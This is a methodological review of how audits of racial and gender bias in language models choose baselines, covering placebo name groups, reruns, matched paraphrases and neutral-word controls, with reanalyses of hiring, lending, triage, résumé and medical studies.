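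The choice of baseline changes the main conclusion. All five models have flip rates above 5%, but only Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano clearly exceed their own Blind rates. DeepSeek exceeds its Blind rate by only 0.1 percentage points, even though it has the strongest directional bias of the five. If the auditors had used the Blind rate as the threshold and ignored direction, they would have missed the clearest evidence of gender bias in their data.

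The Blind rate is an imperfect baseline because a model may be less certain without the patient's age, and an uncertain model changes its answer more easily. This would explain why Nemotron and Mistral flipped more often on identical Blind files than on full files with different genders. Rerunning the full files would give a fairer comparison, but Young and Matthews did this only for Gemini, and on a different provider from the main test. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore list the triage audit among those without a measured rerun rate for the same cases in the same run.

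A threshold measured on another model would not have solved the problem, because neither the developer nor the disclosed size of a model predicted how noisy it would be across the six models that Bellibatlu and colleagues studied. Rerun noise also varied by type of decision. In the clinical agent they studied most closely, it ranged from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for warnings about controlled drugs. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), which prompted Young and Matthews to run their check on Gemini, examined the same kind of variation in five models on eight common tasks, with ten runs each.

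One rerun may not be enough, even when it uses the right model. Rane restarted the same setup three times and found that between 25 and 62 of the 3,380 graded answers differed, depending on which two runs he compared. When he used the pair with the fewest differences as the baseline, his test rejected the third run, although nothing in the setup had changed. He recommends at least three runs. The triage rerun is one comparison with only two flips, and its 95% interval extends from 0.05% to 1.4%.

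An auditor could avoid most of these difficulties by sending four versions of each file to the same provider: the original, an exact copy, a same-group swap and a gender swap. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise sending the versions in random order and recording the time of each request, so that an update to the model affects all of them alike. The auditor could then use the exact copy to measure how much of DeepSeek's 9.9% is rerun noise, and the same-group swap to check whether changing a name alters more decisions than rerunning the same file.

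## Hiring, lending and triage: an audit with placebo groups built from same-group names

In their triage audit, Young and Matthews replaced one name with another from the same pool. Vohra and Ravikiran designed a larger version of this control. They took names that share a race and gender, divided them into invented groups, and had models rank applicants from these groups just as they ranked applicants of different races. The invented groups differ only in their individual names, so any "group difference" an analysis finds between them is a false positive.

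Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage to five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. They wanted to know whether the direction of bias depends on how the auditor asks the question, as a study of charitable aid had suggested.

### The charitable-aid study

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to assess appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Each claimant's name signalled one of four races and one of two genders. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, or divided $10,000 among them. The table compares each group with White claimants, and a positive number means the group did better.

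| Group | Rated one at a time (points) | Ranked side by side (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 (interval includes zero) |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

Only Asian claimants had both a statistically significant advantage in ratings and a significant disadvantage in rankings. Both effects are small. The ranking disadvantage of 0.067 positions is equivalent to dropping one place in every 15 rankings.

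In the dollar task, nearly all the models gave every claimant the same amount when the appeals differed only in the names. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving each claimant a different story, rotating the stories across races so that no race had stronger stories overall. The average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that audits with identical texts understate the disparities that the same models produce in more realistic conditions.

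But these dollar figures are averages of absolute gaps, which can be large by chance alone. When a model splits the money equally, there are no gaps. When the stories differ, the awards vary, and the group averages will differ somewhat by chance. Suppose awards have a standard deviation of $1,000 after adjusting for the story. Over the 120 disguised race bundles that each model saw, a model with no racial preference would still show an average absolute gap of roughly $100 between any two groups. Much of the increase from $36 to $121 could therefore be noise. Lukk could have measured this noise by dividing claimants of one race into invented groups and comparing their awards, but reports no such comparison.

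### Where the applications and names came from

Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 invented cases in each field from *AgentFairBench*, the benchmark by Morla and colleagues. Each case is 40 to 75 words long and gives no name, pronoun, age or location. A loan file, for example, gives income, debts and credit history, and a triage file gives symptoms and vital signs. Some cases are clearly strong and some clearly weak, but the largest share are borderline, because a small preference is most likely to change the decision in those cases.

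Morla and colleagues asked one practitioner in each field to review the cases. The reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels, but with only two-thirds of the triage labels. The triage reviewer objected that a yes-or-no decision on escalation fits the task poorly, because triage sets an order of treatment and doesn't turn patients away. Vohra and Ravikiran use the same kind of yes-or-no decision in their triage audit.

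The audit used Lukk's 40 full names, five for each race and gender. Lukk had chosen them from a published database of names that people had rated, taking those closest to average on perceived competence and hard work. The resulting pools differ little on either trait, so a gap between races is less likely to be a response to how competent the names sound. This matching may also hide a real bias. If a model marks down Black applicants because it associates them with lower competence, names that people consider equally competent may not trigger that association.

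Morla and colleagues checked what their 30 names convey, most of which come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's lists. Ten volunteers saw each name without an application, and all of them identified the intended race every time. They also rated Black names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings, but never rated White names that way, and they took Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad in 95% of ratings. Four language models also identified every name's race but differed on social status. One classified 93% of Black names as lower in status, and another classified none that way. Morla and colleagues therefore interpret their results as responses to everything a name suggests, and they don't treat results for Hispanic names as effects of race.

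These checks don't apply to the 40 names in the later audit, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure what the models infer from those names. If a model infers little about race from a name, the audit will find no difference, even if the model would discriminate when an applicant's race was stated.

### Four kinds of ranking bundle

In the ranking task, each prompt contains a *bundle* of four applications, and the model orders them by priority, with ties allowed. Vohra and Ravikiran built four kinds of bundle, and each model ranked 150 bundles of each kind in each field.

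| Bundle | Applications | What distinguishes the four applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | One application, four times | Names of four races |
| Irrelevant detail | One application, four times | A hobby or neighborhood; the names share a race and gender |
| Disguised | Four applications of different quality | Names of four races |
| Placebo | Four applications of different quality | Names of one race and gender, in invented groups |

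A placebo bundle might contain Latoya Washington, Octavia Jefferson, Yvette Washington and Aisha Washington, all from the pool for Black women. The auditors assign them to groups 1 to 4, which stand in for the four races in a disguised bundle. They rotate the groups so that each gets strong and weak applications, and early and late positions in the list, equally often. They can then run the same regression they use for race.

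Suppose the model puts group 2 ahead of group 1 by 0.1 positions. Race and gender can't be the reason, so the difference must come from the individual names, random variation, or a mistake in the rotation or the analysis. If Black and White applicants also differ by 0.1 positions, the audit has no evidence of a response to race.

Placebo groups built from same-group names test more of the audit than a single same-group swap does. They also go through the averaging, the regression and the correction for multiple tests, and they produce a signed gap that the auditor can compare directly with the racial gap.

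Vohra and Ravikiran say that the placebo bundles estimate how often their design produces false positives. However, the paper and its appendices don't give a false-positive rate or the difference between the invented groups. They report only how often models tied the applicants and whether the models identified the task as a fairness test.

| Bundle | Tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words | Black–White gap in hiring (positions) |
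|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 100% | 100% | 89% | None, because all tied |
| Irrelevant detail | 100% | 100% | 89% | Not applicable |
| Disguised | 0% | 70% | 2% | +0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Placebo | 0% | 74% | 5% | Invented-group gap not reported |

The missing number matters because the audit's intervals and p-values depend on assumptions about how the errors behave, and the placebo groups were the direct check on those assumptions. One invented contrast would not be enough, since even a sound analysis gives a false alarm in 5% of tests. The auditors would need to divide the names in many ways and count how often the gap is significant, keeping each name in the same invented group throughout a division. If Latoya Washington is in group 1 in one bundle and group 3 in the next, the effect of her name averages out, and the invented groups look more alike than real groups would. The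 paper doesn't say which method it used.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) reports a fuller check of this kind for a different question, whether combinations of attributes have effects beyond those of each attribute alone. Its benchmark rebuilds datasets from three models' real answers so that they contain no such combined effects, then adds effects of known size to some of them. Any detection in the other datasets is a false positive, so the error rate is the proportion of those datasets with at least one detection.

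Vohra and Ravikiran have released their raw responses, so other researchers could still calculate the placebo contrasts. The ratings are suitable for this because the auditors put all 40 names on all 12 applications in each field. Researchers could split the ten Black names into two groups of five in 126 ways and measure how much the two groups' ratings typically differ.

Placebo groups wouldn't reveal every error. The part of the hiring audit that put Black and White names on different applications produced a false racial gap of 0.32 points under one rewording of the instructions, because the schedule assigned names in a cycle and never paired some names with some applications. If such a cycle gave every Black name the same weak applications, placebo groups drawn from the Black names would all be equally disadvantaged, and the placebo test would not detect the error.

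### What the placebo and irrelevant-detail bundles revealed

The placebo bundles did expose a flaw in a different measurement. The auditors showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request was for, with "a test of fairness or demographic bias" among the options. Models chose that option for 70% of disguised bundles and 74% of placebo bundles, where all the applicants had the same race and gender. The multiple-choice question evidently prompts the answer, so the 70% figure doesn't show that models saw through the disguise. When models described the purpose in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of disguised bundles and 5% of placebo bundles.

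All five models in the later audit tied every irrelevant-detail bundle, in which only a hobby or neighborhood differed. Their equal treatment of the applicants in transparent bundles is therefore not specific to race. Lukk suspected that models treat such applicants equally because they recognize a test of racial bias, noting that they rarely split money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of the claimant's need. But the cause of need is a reason to give different amounts. A hobby is a closer comparison because it should be as irrelevant as a name. The equal treatment may still reflect awareness of a test, since the models called the hobby bundles fairness tests just as often as the name bundles.

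The main difference between the two ranking tasks is also whether models may tie. Lukk required a strict order and excluded tied answers. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that forcing models to choose may explain part of the reversal, but this is unlikely for the disguised bundles. Lukk's models tied only 0.06% of the disguised race bundles, and the models in the later audit tied none, although they were allowed to. Yet the Asian penalty in Lukk's data, as recalculated by Vohra and Ravikiran, is larger in disguised bundles (0.075 positions) than in transparent ones (0.050).

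### Ratings, decisions and rankings by race

The planned analysis has 36 contrasts. It compares Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each with White applicants, and women with men, in three fields and three formats (a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a disguised ranking). None of the 36 was significant after correction for multiple testing. The table gives the main comparisons between Black and White applicants, where positive numbers favor Black applicants.

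| Field and format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Hiring, yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Hiring, disguised ranking | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to 0.20 |

In the hiring ratings, Black applicants receive one extra point in about every 21 applications. The lending result is almost the same size but more precise, with a p-value of about 0.002. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values. With 36 tests, a single small p-value has to be below 0.0014 to pass, so the lending contrast narrowly missed. The auditors describe the rating advantage as falling short of the correction threshold and don't claim that it is zero.

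The direction matches earlier results. Lukk's models rated Black claimants 0.09 points higher, and Morla and colleagues found the lowest hiring scores for White men's names in all four of their significant results. This audit shares its names with Lukk's study and its applications with Morla and colleagues' study, so the results are not independent. Still, together they make a small advantage for Black names in one-at-a-time scoring more plausible than a penalty.

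In the yes-or-no format, there were 600 hiring decisions for each race, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points is about one decision. A gap this small, with an interval this narrow, suggests that the models almost always made the same decision on an application whatever the name. Few of the 12 applications can have been close enough to a model's cut-off for a name to change the decision.

Vohra and Ravikiran's primary test, chosen in advance, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants differs between ratings and rankings. The estimated difference is 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which they acknowledge is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk found. The focus on Black applicants is also odd, because Lukk reported a rating advantage for Black claimants but no ranking penalty. The reversal was clearest for Asian claimants. The corresponding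 estimate for Asian applicants in hiring is −0.02, with an even wider interval of −0.29 to 0.24.

The order of the list also affected rankings. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings in any field was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the audit doesn't show that position matters more than race or gender. The advantage of being first would bias an audit that always listed the White applicant first, but these auditors rotated the groups through the list, so it doesn't bias their racial contrasts.

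Most of these results come from models that answered without reasoning first. The auditors could not turn off Gemini's reasoning, so they ran it at its lowest setting. When they enabled reasoning for two models, the Black advantage in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning reduces the gap.

### Planted disparities

To check that the audit could detect a disparity, Vohra and Ravikiran added four disparities of known size, measured in standard deviations, to the triage rankings and ran their analysis on the altered data.

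| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Lukk's Asian penalty of 0.067 positions is about 0.06 standard deviations on this scale, so the triage rankings would probably have missed it.

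Planting a disparity in the rankings tests whether the statistics can detect it, but not whether the language model responds to names. Morla and colleagues tested their software in a similar way. When a simulated model took 25 points off every Black woman's score, the benchmark detected the disparity, and when a simulated model ignored names, the benchmark correctly reported none.

Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. The Asian ranking penalty was 0.064 positions, almost exactly the published figure, and the Black rating advantage was 0.193 points. Both effects were in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero, so the rerun doesn't confirm either effect.

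### Why only hiring excludes a ranking penalty

The strongest evidence against large effects comes from equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a gap of a stated size. The auditors took their bounds from Lukk's results, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. In hiring, the 90% interval for the rating gap reaches 0.084 points, just inside the bound. The intervals for the lending and triage rating gaps are further inside it.

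The original ranking data were too imprecise to pass the test in any field. After seeing the hiring result, the auditors collected another 600 disguised hiring bundles per model, for a total of 750. The estimated gap became +0.008 positions, with a 90% interval from about −0.04 to 0.05, which is within the bounds. They added no bundles in lending or triage, where the standard errors are 0.047 and 0.083 positions. The 90% intervals there extend at least 0.077 and 0.137 positions on each side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would have failed the test.

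The hiring result of "no ranking penalty" also covers only the comparison between Black and White applicants, although the bound comes from Lukk's Asian contrast. Every disguised bundle includes an Asian applicant, so the auditors could run the same test for Asian applicants, the group Lukk found at a disadvantage.

The result also depends on how much individual names vary. A regression with a term for each name gave an interval five times as wide on the new bundles as on the original ones, despite four times as much data. The auditors concluded that this regression could not separate the effects of individual names from the effect of race, and replaced it with one that has no such terms. The narrower interval therefore applies only to these ten Black and ten White names. To extend it to other names, we need to know how much results differ between names of the same race.

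A rough calculation suggests that the hiring test would still pass if the true average positions of same-race names had a standard deviation of up to about 0.05. Vohra and Ravikiran estimate the variation among names at only 0.004 standard deviations of the outcome, or about 0.005 positions, well within that limit. When they left out each name in turn, or each of the 12 applications in a field, no main contrast moved by more than 0.02. A shift of 0.02 would be small for most purposes, but it is large relative to the Black advantage in hiring ratings, which is only 0.04 standard deviations.

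These checks treat each full name as a separate item, but all ten Black applicants have the surname Washington or Jefferson. If a model responds to one of those surnames, the response affects at least four of the ten names, so leaving out one name at a time will barely reveal it. Placebo groups would detect it only if the surnames were unevenly divided between them. A larger set of surnames would help distinguish a response to Black applicants from a response to these two surnames.

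## Reruns and paraphrases as substitutes for a same-group swap

Many audits have no same-group swap. The auditor may have used only one name from each group on a file, or changed a stated gender instead of a name. As a substitute, auditors usually resubmit the same file or reword it. Neither measures how much the output changes when one name replaces another from the same group, so the difference between groups can exceed the baseline without showing that the model responded to race, or fall below it even though the model favors one group.

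### Résumé summaries compared with reruns

*Bias in the Tails* examines how language models summarize résumés. The researchers built 1,073 invented résumés from standard US descriptions of job tasks and paired them with real job postings. They gave each résumé eight names, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and asked four models for a summary with three sentences on the applicant's experience followed by one on how it fitted the job. The researchers told the models to call the applicant "they" and discarded the few summaries that included a name, so they could compare the rest word for word.

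The researchers compared summaries written for different names under one random seed, the number that starts a model's random draws, with summaries written for one name under different seeds. They measured word overlap by the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. If two sentences have 20 distinct words each and share 19, their similarity is 19/21, or 0.90.

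In all four models, summaries for different names overlapped less than summaries for the same name. The gap was at most 0.010 for GPT-4o-mini and between 0.021 and 0.070 for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, depending on the sentence. A gap of 0.05 means about one extra changed word for every two 20-word sentences.

The researchers also used a classifier to score the fourth sentence for *agency*, or how far the wording presents the applicant as someone who leads and takes initiative. For one chief executive job, Llama credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and with "staff management" under a Black man's. The sentences scored 0.08 and 0.90 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1, although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

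A change in agency counted as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes the same model produced on reruns. For each model, the table shows the pair of groups with the highest rate of large changes.

| Model | Average change on a rerun | Average change after a name swap | Rate of large changes, relative to reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.079 | 0.081 | 1.06 |
| Qwen | 0.054 | 0.077 | 1.51 |
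| Llama | 0.036 | 0.063 | 1.76 |
| Gemma | 0.025 | 0.048 | 1.93 |

The researchers conclude that names affect the three open models much more than they affect GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini's wording changed the most after a name swap. Its ratio is close to 1 because its wording changed almost as much without a swap.

Reruns set a very low baseline for the open models. All four models ran at a temperature of zero, where the seed should make no difference, so the reruns captured only small variations in how the hardware did the calculations. Gemma's agency score was exactly the same in 77% of reruns, compared with 28% for GPT-4o-mini. When a model nearly always gives the same result, almost any edit, perhaps even moving a comma, will have an effect larger than the rerun noise.

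### Why a response to names is not yet a response to groups

Even if a name swap changes the output more than a rerun does, that doesn't show which part of the swap the model responds to. Replacing Greg with Todd might alter a summary as much as replacing Greg with Jamal.

*Bias in the Tails* can't rule this out because each résumé has only one name from each group. The paper calls part of its baseline "within-group", but that part uses the same name under two seeds. Each name pool contains 40 first names, so a ninth version of each résumé, with a second name from one of the pools, would have provided a same-group swap.

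The researchers offer some evidence that demographic groups matter. In a regression on 3.2 million pairs of names, swaps between a man's and a woman's name of the same race caused fewer large changes than swaps between races. They infer that the demographic contrast between names drives the changes, not the names' surface form. However, all applicants of one race had the same surname, such as Washington for Black applicants and Schwartz for White ones. Swaps within a race therefore changed only the first name, while swaps between races changed both names, which could explain the difference. The researchers found that a difference in length between the names didn't matter, but this doesn't rule out an effect of surface form, because two names of equal length can differ in every letter.

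The regression also includes a fairer comparison, because swaps between races always replaced both names, whether or not the gender changed. Among these swaps, keeping the gender the same lowered the odds of a large change by at most 6%, so gender had little effect on how unstable the summaries were.

In a further test, two models acted as recruiters and scored the applicants from either the résumés or Gemma's summaries. At one cut-off, the decision differed for 2.9% to 10.2% of name pairs, depending on the recruiter model and what it read. The researchers did not compare these rates with a rerun rate, so the figures don't show how much the names contributed. Rerun noise may be substantial in the files that matter most, because 72 to 88% of the cases with a large change after a name swap also had a large change on a rerun.

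### Matching a paraphrase to the size of the edit

Yang and colleagues argue for a baseline that includes the effect of editing. They draw on causal inference, the study of how to establish causes from data. A known difficulty in that field is that one treatment can come in several versions. "Exercise" may mean running or swimming, for example, and if these affect the heart differently, there is no single effect of exercise. Similarly, an auditor can make a patient female by changing "28M" to "28F", by changing the pronouns or by changing the name, and a model may respond differently to each. Every such edit is a *compound treatment*, which changes both the patient's gender and the words that convey it.

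Researchers have proposed three remedies: defining the treatment so narrowly that its versions no longer matter, trying many versions and showing that the effect is stable, or estimating an average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of averaging and test whether the demographic edit changes outputs more than a harmless edit does. An audit with a large name pool is closer to trying many versions, because each name is another way to signal the same group, whereas a paraphrase keeps that signal the same and changes other parts of the prompt.

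The harmless edit has to be about as large as the demographic one. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient descriptions and asked a small Llama model whether each patient could manage at home. The answer flipped in 6% of cases when the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it changed 60%. They therefore measured the share of tokens the demographic edit changed in each text and gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed nearly the same share. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

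Their main measure of change is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD). If P and Q are the model's probabilities for each possible answer before and after the edit, and M is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k)/M(k)]

and the sum runs over the possible answers k. The result is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the JSD is 0.021, although the answer is still yes and a flip rate would record no change. A fall from 55% to 45% flips the answer but gives a JSD of only 0.007. The measure detects changes in confidence well, but a larger value doesn't always mean a more serious consequence for the patient.

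A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the JSD of the demographic edit is higher, on average across files, than the JSD of the paraphrase. Pairing the two edits within each file prevents a few very sensitive files from distorting the comparison, since those files tend to react to both.

### Gender edits in medical questions

On medical exam questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues also tested a version with 70 billion parameters. It changed fewer answers, 7.4% after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, but the difference between the two edits was statistically significant (p = 0.04), as was the difference in JSD (p = 0.02). The larger model therefore seems to respond to gender beyond its general sensitivity to edits, though the effect is modest. The paper's abstract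 and opening figure include only the smaller model's result.

They then reanalyzed a study that had reported sensitivity to gender. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked four language models and 36 medical students whether patients should manage at home, visit a clinic, or receive further resources such as a lab test. They used one of the models, Llama-3-8B, to edit the patient descriptions, either by swapping or removing the patient's gender or by making the style uncertain or colorful. They concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than the students.

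They measured stability by *mutual information*, which expresses how well the answer to the original file predicts the answer to the edited one. Mutual information can't be high when nearly all the answers are the same. This is a serious weakness here, because Gourabathina and colleagues report that the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended further resources. Suppose a model answers yes to 99 of 100 files and never changes an answer. Its mutual information is about 0.06. Human readers who say yes to half the files and change 20% of their answers would score about 0.19, so the measure would rate them as more stable than the model.

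Yang and colleagues reran the gender and style edits on two Llama models, with 100 patient descriptions, three questions and five measures of change. Of the 120 tests against matched paraphrases, only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five concerned the colorful style in the smaller model, where the rewrite flipped the decision about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. None of the 60 tests on gender edits was significant.

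With 100 files, the flip-rate tests could detect only large effects. Even if no paraphrase flipped a decision that the gender edit left unchanged, the bootstrap test would have required at least six extra flips from the gender edit to reach the corrected threshold, so it would have missed a gender effect of three or four percentage points. The JSD-based tests are more sensitive, and they also detected no effect.

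### Rerun noise and paraphrases on the same files

Yang and colleagues also compared the edits with rerun noise, which shows how much the choice of baseline matters on the same files. They sampled ten answers to each version of each file at temperature 0.7. For each of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, they shuffled the answers between the original and edited versions to see how much the two sets would differ by chance.

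The edits exceeded rerun noise in 14 of the 24 combinations, including two of the three questions after a gender swap in the larger model. In 12 of those 14, the edit did not significantly exceed the paraphrase baseline on any of the five measures. An auditor who only reran the files would have reported that the larger model was sensitive to gender, but would not have reported this if they had used paraphrases as the baseline.

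In the smaller model, the effect of the gender swap did not exceed rerun noise on any question. On the question about managing at home, the swap changed the two models' answers by almost the same amount, but the larger model had less than half as much rerun noise as the smaller one. As with the résumé summaries, the steadier model looks more responsive partly because its baseline is lower.

The change of baseline doesn't fully explain the drop from 14 to 2, because the two tests also differ in other ways. The rerun test uses sampled answers to check whether the original and edited files differ at all. The paraphrase test uses probabilities or majority votes to check whether one edit causes more change than another, which is harder to establish. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't try to separate the causes. They could do so by also drawing ten answers to each paraphrased file and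 counting how many paraphrases change the answers by more than rerun noise.

### The same amount of change in a consistent direction

A demographic edit can cause no more change than a paraphrase and still favor one group. Yang and colleagues' clearest example is their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios from the AI company Anthropic. They used 70 scenarios that state a person's age, race and gender outright, without relying on a name. With a 60-year-old White man as the reference, they made 14 contrasts, each changing one attribute. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 contrasts differed significantly from matched paraphrases, and the paper describes the demographic signal as indistinguishable from the response to a paraphrase.

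The appendix on DiscrimEval shows that this conclusion covers only the amount of change. The five measures were JSD, the related KL divergence, flip rate, mutual information and a correlation between the answers before and after the edit. None of them measures which group gains. The appendix reports average signed shifts, such as the 1.00 for Black, but states that they are not among the test statistics.

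Suppose that calling a person Black raises the log-odds by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while paraphrases raise them by 1 in 35 scenarios and lower them by 1 in the other 35. If every scenario starts at even odds, the two edits have the same JSD, and the paired test finds no difference. But the label helps the applicant in every scenario, while the paraphrases have no effect on average.

The published figures don't show whether the real data look like this, because the paper reports neither the spread of the shifts across scenarios nor the average signed shift that the paraphrases caused. Yang and colleagues defend the null result by noting that JSD and KL were the most sensitive measures in their simulations. But those simulations represent a demographic effect as random shifts that average to zero, so they don't test whether the measures can detect a consistent advantage.

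Yang and colleagues found an effect when they tested whether swapping gender shifted a model's answers in a consistent direction. They gave two Qwen models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gendered words, and asked for the person's profession. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.49 in the larger model and 0.52 in the smaller one, with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. The gender swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, because most biographies made the profession so obvious that a shift of that size couldn't change the answer.

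The estimate hardly depends on the baseline. For the larger model, it was −0.485 against paraphrases and −0.488 against biographies that began with an irrelevant sentence. Half the swaps changed the person from male to female and half from female to male, so any general shift caused by rewording canceled out.

### When the baseline shifts the result

This cancellation fails when every swap goes in the same direction, as happened in part of the reanalysis of Q-Pain, a set of 50 patient descriptions with a question about whether to prescribe pain medication. An earlier study used Q-Pain and found that GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, denied treatment to Asian men more often than to other groups. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups, including three in which Asian men had higher denial rates. For four of the five,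 rewording one group's descriptions also changed the denial rate significantly, which they think casts doubt on race as the explanation.

That conclusion needs a further step, because a rewording that raises the chance of denial by three points for everyone can't create a gap between Asian and Hispanic men whose files have the same wording. But the reworded files do show that an edit without demographic meaning can push GPT-2 consistently in one direction, so the words used for Asian men might do the same for reasons unrelated to race. Each file included a patient's name as well as a stated race, so replacing one Asian man's name with another's would have tested whether particular names caused part of the gap.

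A follow-up estimated the effect of race on the log-odds of treatment by subtracting the result for a reworded White patient's file from the result for a Black or Asian patient's file. The table shows the estimates for GPT-2 with two kinds of rewording.

| Change to the White patient's file | Black patients | Asian patients | Asian minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant sentence at the start | +0.034 | −0.087 | −0.121 |
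| A matched paraphrase | +0.117 | −0.004 | −0.121 |

The Asian disadvantage was significant against the irrelevant sentence and disappeared against the paraphrase. The estimates for Asian and Black patients both rise by 0.083 when the baseline changes, so the difference between them stays the same. The results for Asian patients therefore differ because of how the two rewordings affected the White patients' files, not because of how GPT-2 treated Asian patients. To measure the signed gap, an auditor should compare the groups' files in their original wording, then use other names or labels to judge how large a gap could arise by chance.

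### When a paraphrase sets the bar too high

A paraphrase is a fair baseline only if it preserves the meaning. In the example with the 58-token description, "fairly intense" may sound slightly more serious than "somewhat intense", and a model that recommends a clinic visit after that change could be responding sensibly to a worse symptom. The corresponding gender swap does not change how the pain is described. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes in meaning inflate the baseline, so a real response to gender may not exceed it.

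Matching the share of tokens changed doesn't solve this, because some tokens can matter far more than others. A word in a symptom description probably affects a medical decision more than a word elsewhere in the file. A same-group name swap avoids this problem because it leaves the symptom description unchanged.

Two checks provide some reassurance about the medical results. Yang and colleagues also compared the gender edits with files that began "A family member came with me to the appointment", which doesn't change the symptoms, and again found no significant gender effect. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked the smaller model whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases, far more often than after a paraphrase. The method can therefore detect an overwhelming effect, but this is little evidence that it would detect a moderate one.

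For very large edits, a paraphrase baseline can instead be too low. The median colorful rewrite changed the equivalent of 53% of the original tokens, and some changed the equivalent of several times the original length. GPT-5.2 often could not produce paraphrases that changed as much. This made the baseline somewhat too low for the colorful rewrites, the only edit that exceeded it, though Yang and colleagues think the shortfall was too small in most files to explain the result.

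### A neutral word in place of a racial label

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* uses the word "standing" as a control for the labels "White" and "Black". Its selection task describes two people and asks, for example, which of them wants to study science. The researchers add the same word to both descriptions, so "a man and a woman" becomes "a Black man and a Black woman", and measure the change in the F1 score.

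The average rise of 0.102 for "Black" conceals large differences between the five models.

| Model | "White" | "Black" | "standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +0.016 | +0.201 | −0.036 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | +0.065 | +0.174 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | +0.034 | +0.118 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.002 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Three models account for nearly all of the effect. In Qwen3-235B, "standing" changed the score more than either racial label did. The researchers ran each item only once, so they can't say how much of these smaller shifts is rerun noise.

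The control helps show whether adding a racial label matters more than adding any word. It doesn't change the difference between the two labels, because subtracting the same shift from both leaves their average difference at 0.077. A higher F1 score means more correct answers, not better treatment of Black people. Because both people in an item get the label, the test can't show whether a model favors one race over another.

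One neutral word is also a weak baseline. "Standing" describes a posture, which may clash with a story about two people walking in a park, and another adjective might have had a different effect. Testing ten or twenty irrelevant words would show how much the shift varies from word to word, much as a pool of names shows how much it varies from name to name.

The figures also conflict with the benchmark's main results, in which GPT-5-mini has an F1 score of 0.988 on selection items about gender and adding "Black" raises it by 0.004. The score can't exceed 1, so it couldn't rise by 0.201 from that starting point. The control must have used other items or a different calculation, but the paper doesn't specify which. Until the researchers clarify this, the result is only tentative evidence that the meaning of the label matters.

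### Choosing a control for the auditor's question

Rerunning a file shows an auditor whether the applicant would get the same decision on a second attempt. A same-group swap can't show this because it also changes the name. Rerunning is also a cheap way for a company to find unstable cases without knowing anyone's race. *Bias in the Tails* suggests sending these cases to a person for review, because a single repeat flags roughly three-quarters of the résumés whose summaries change greatly with the name.

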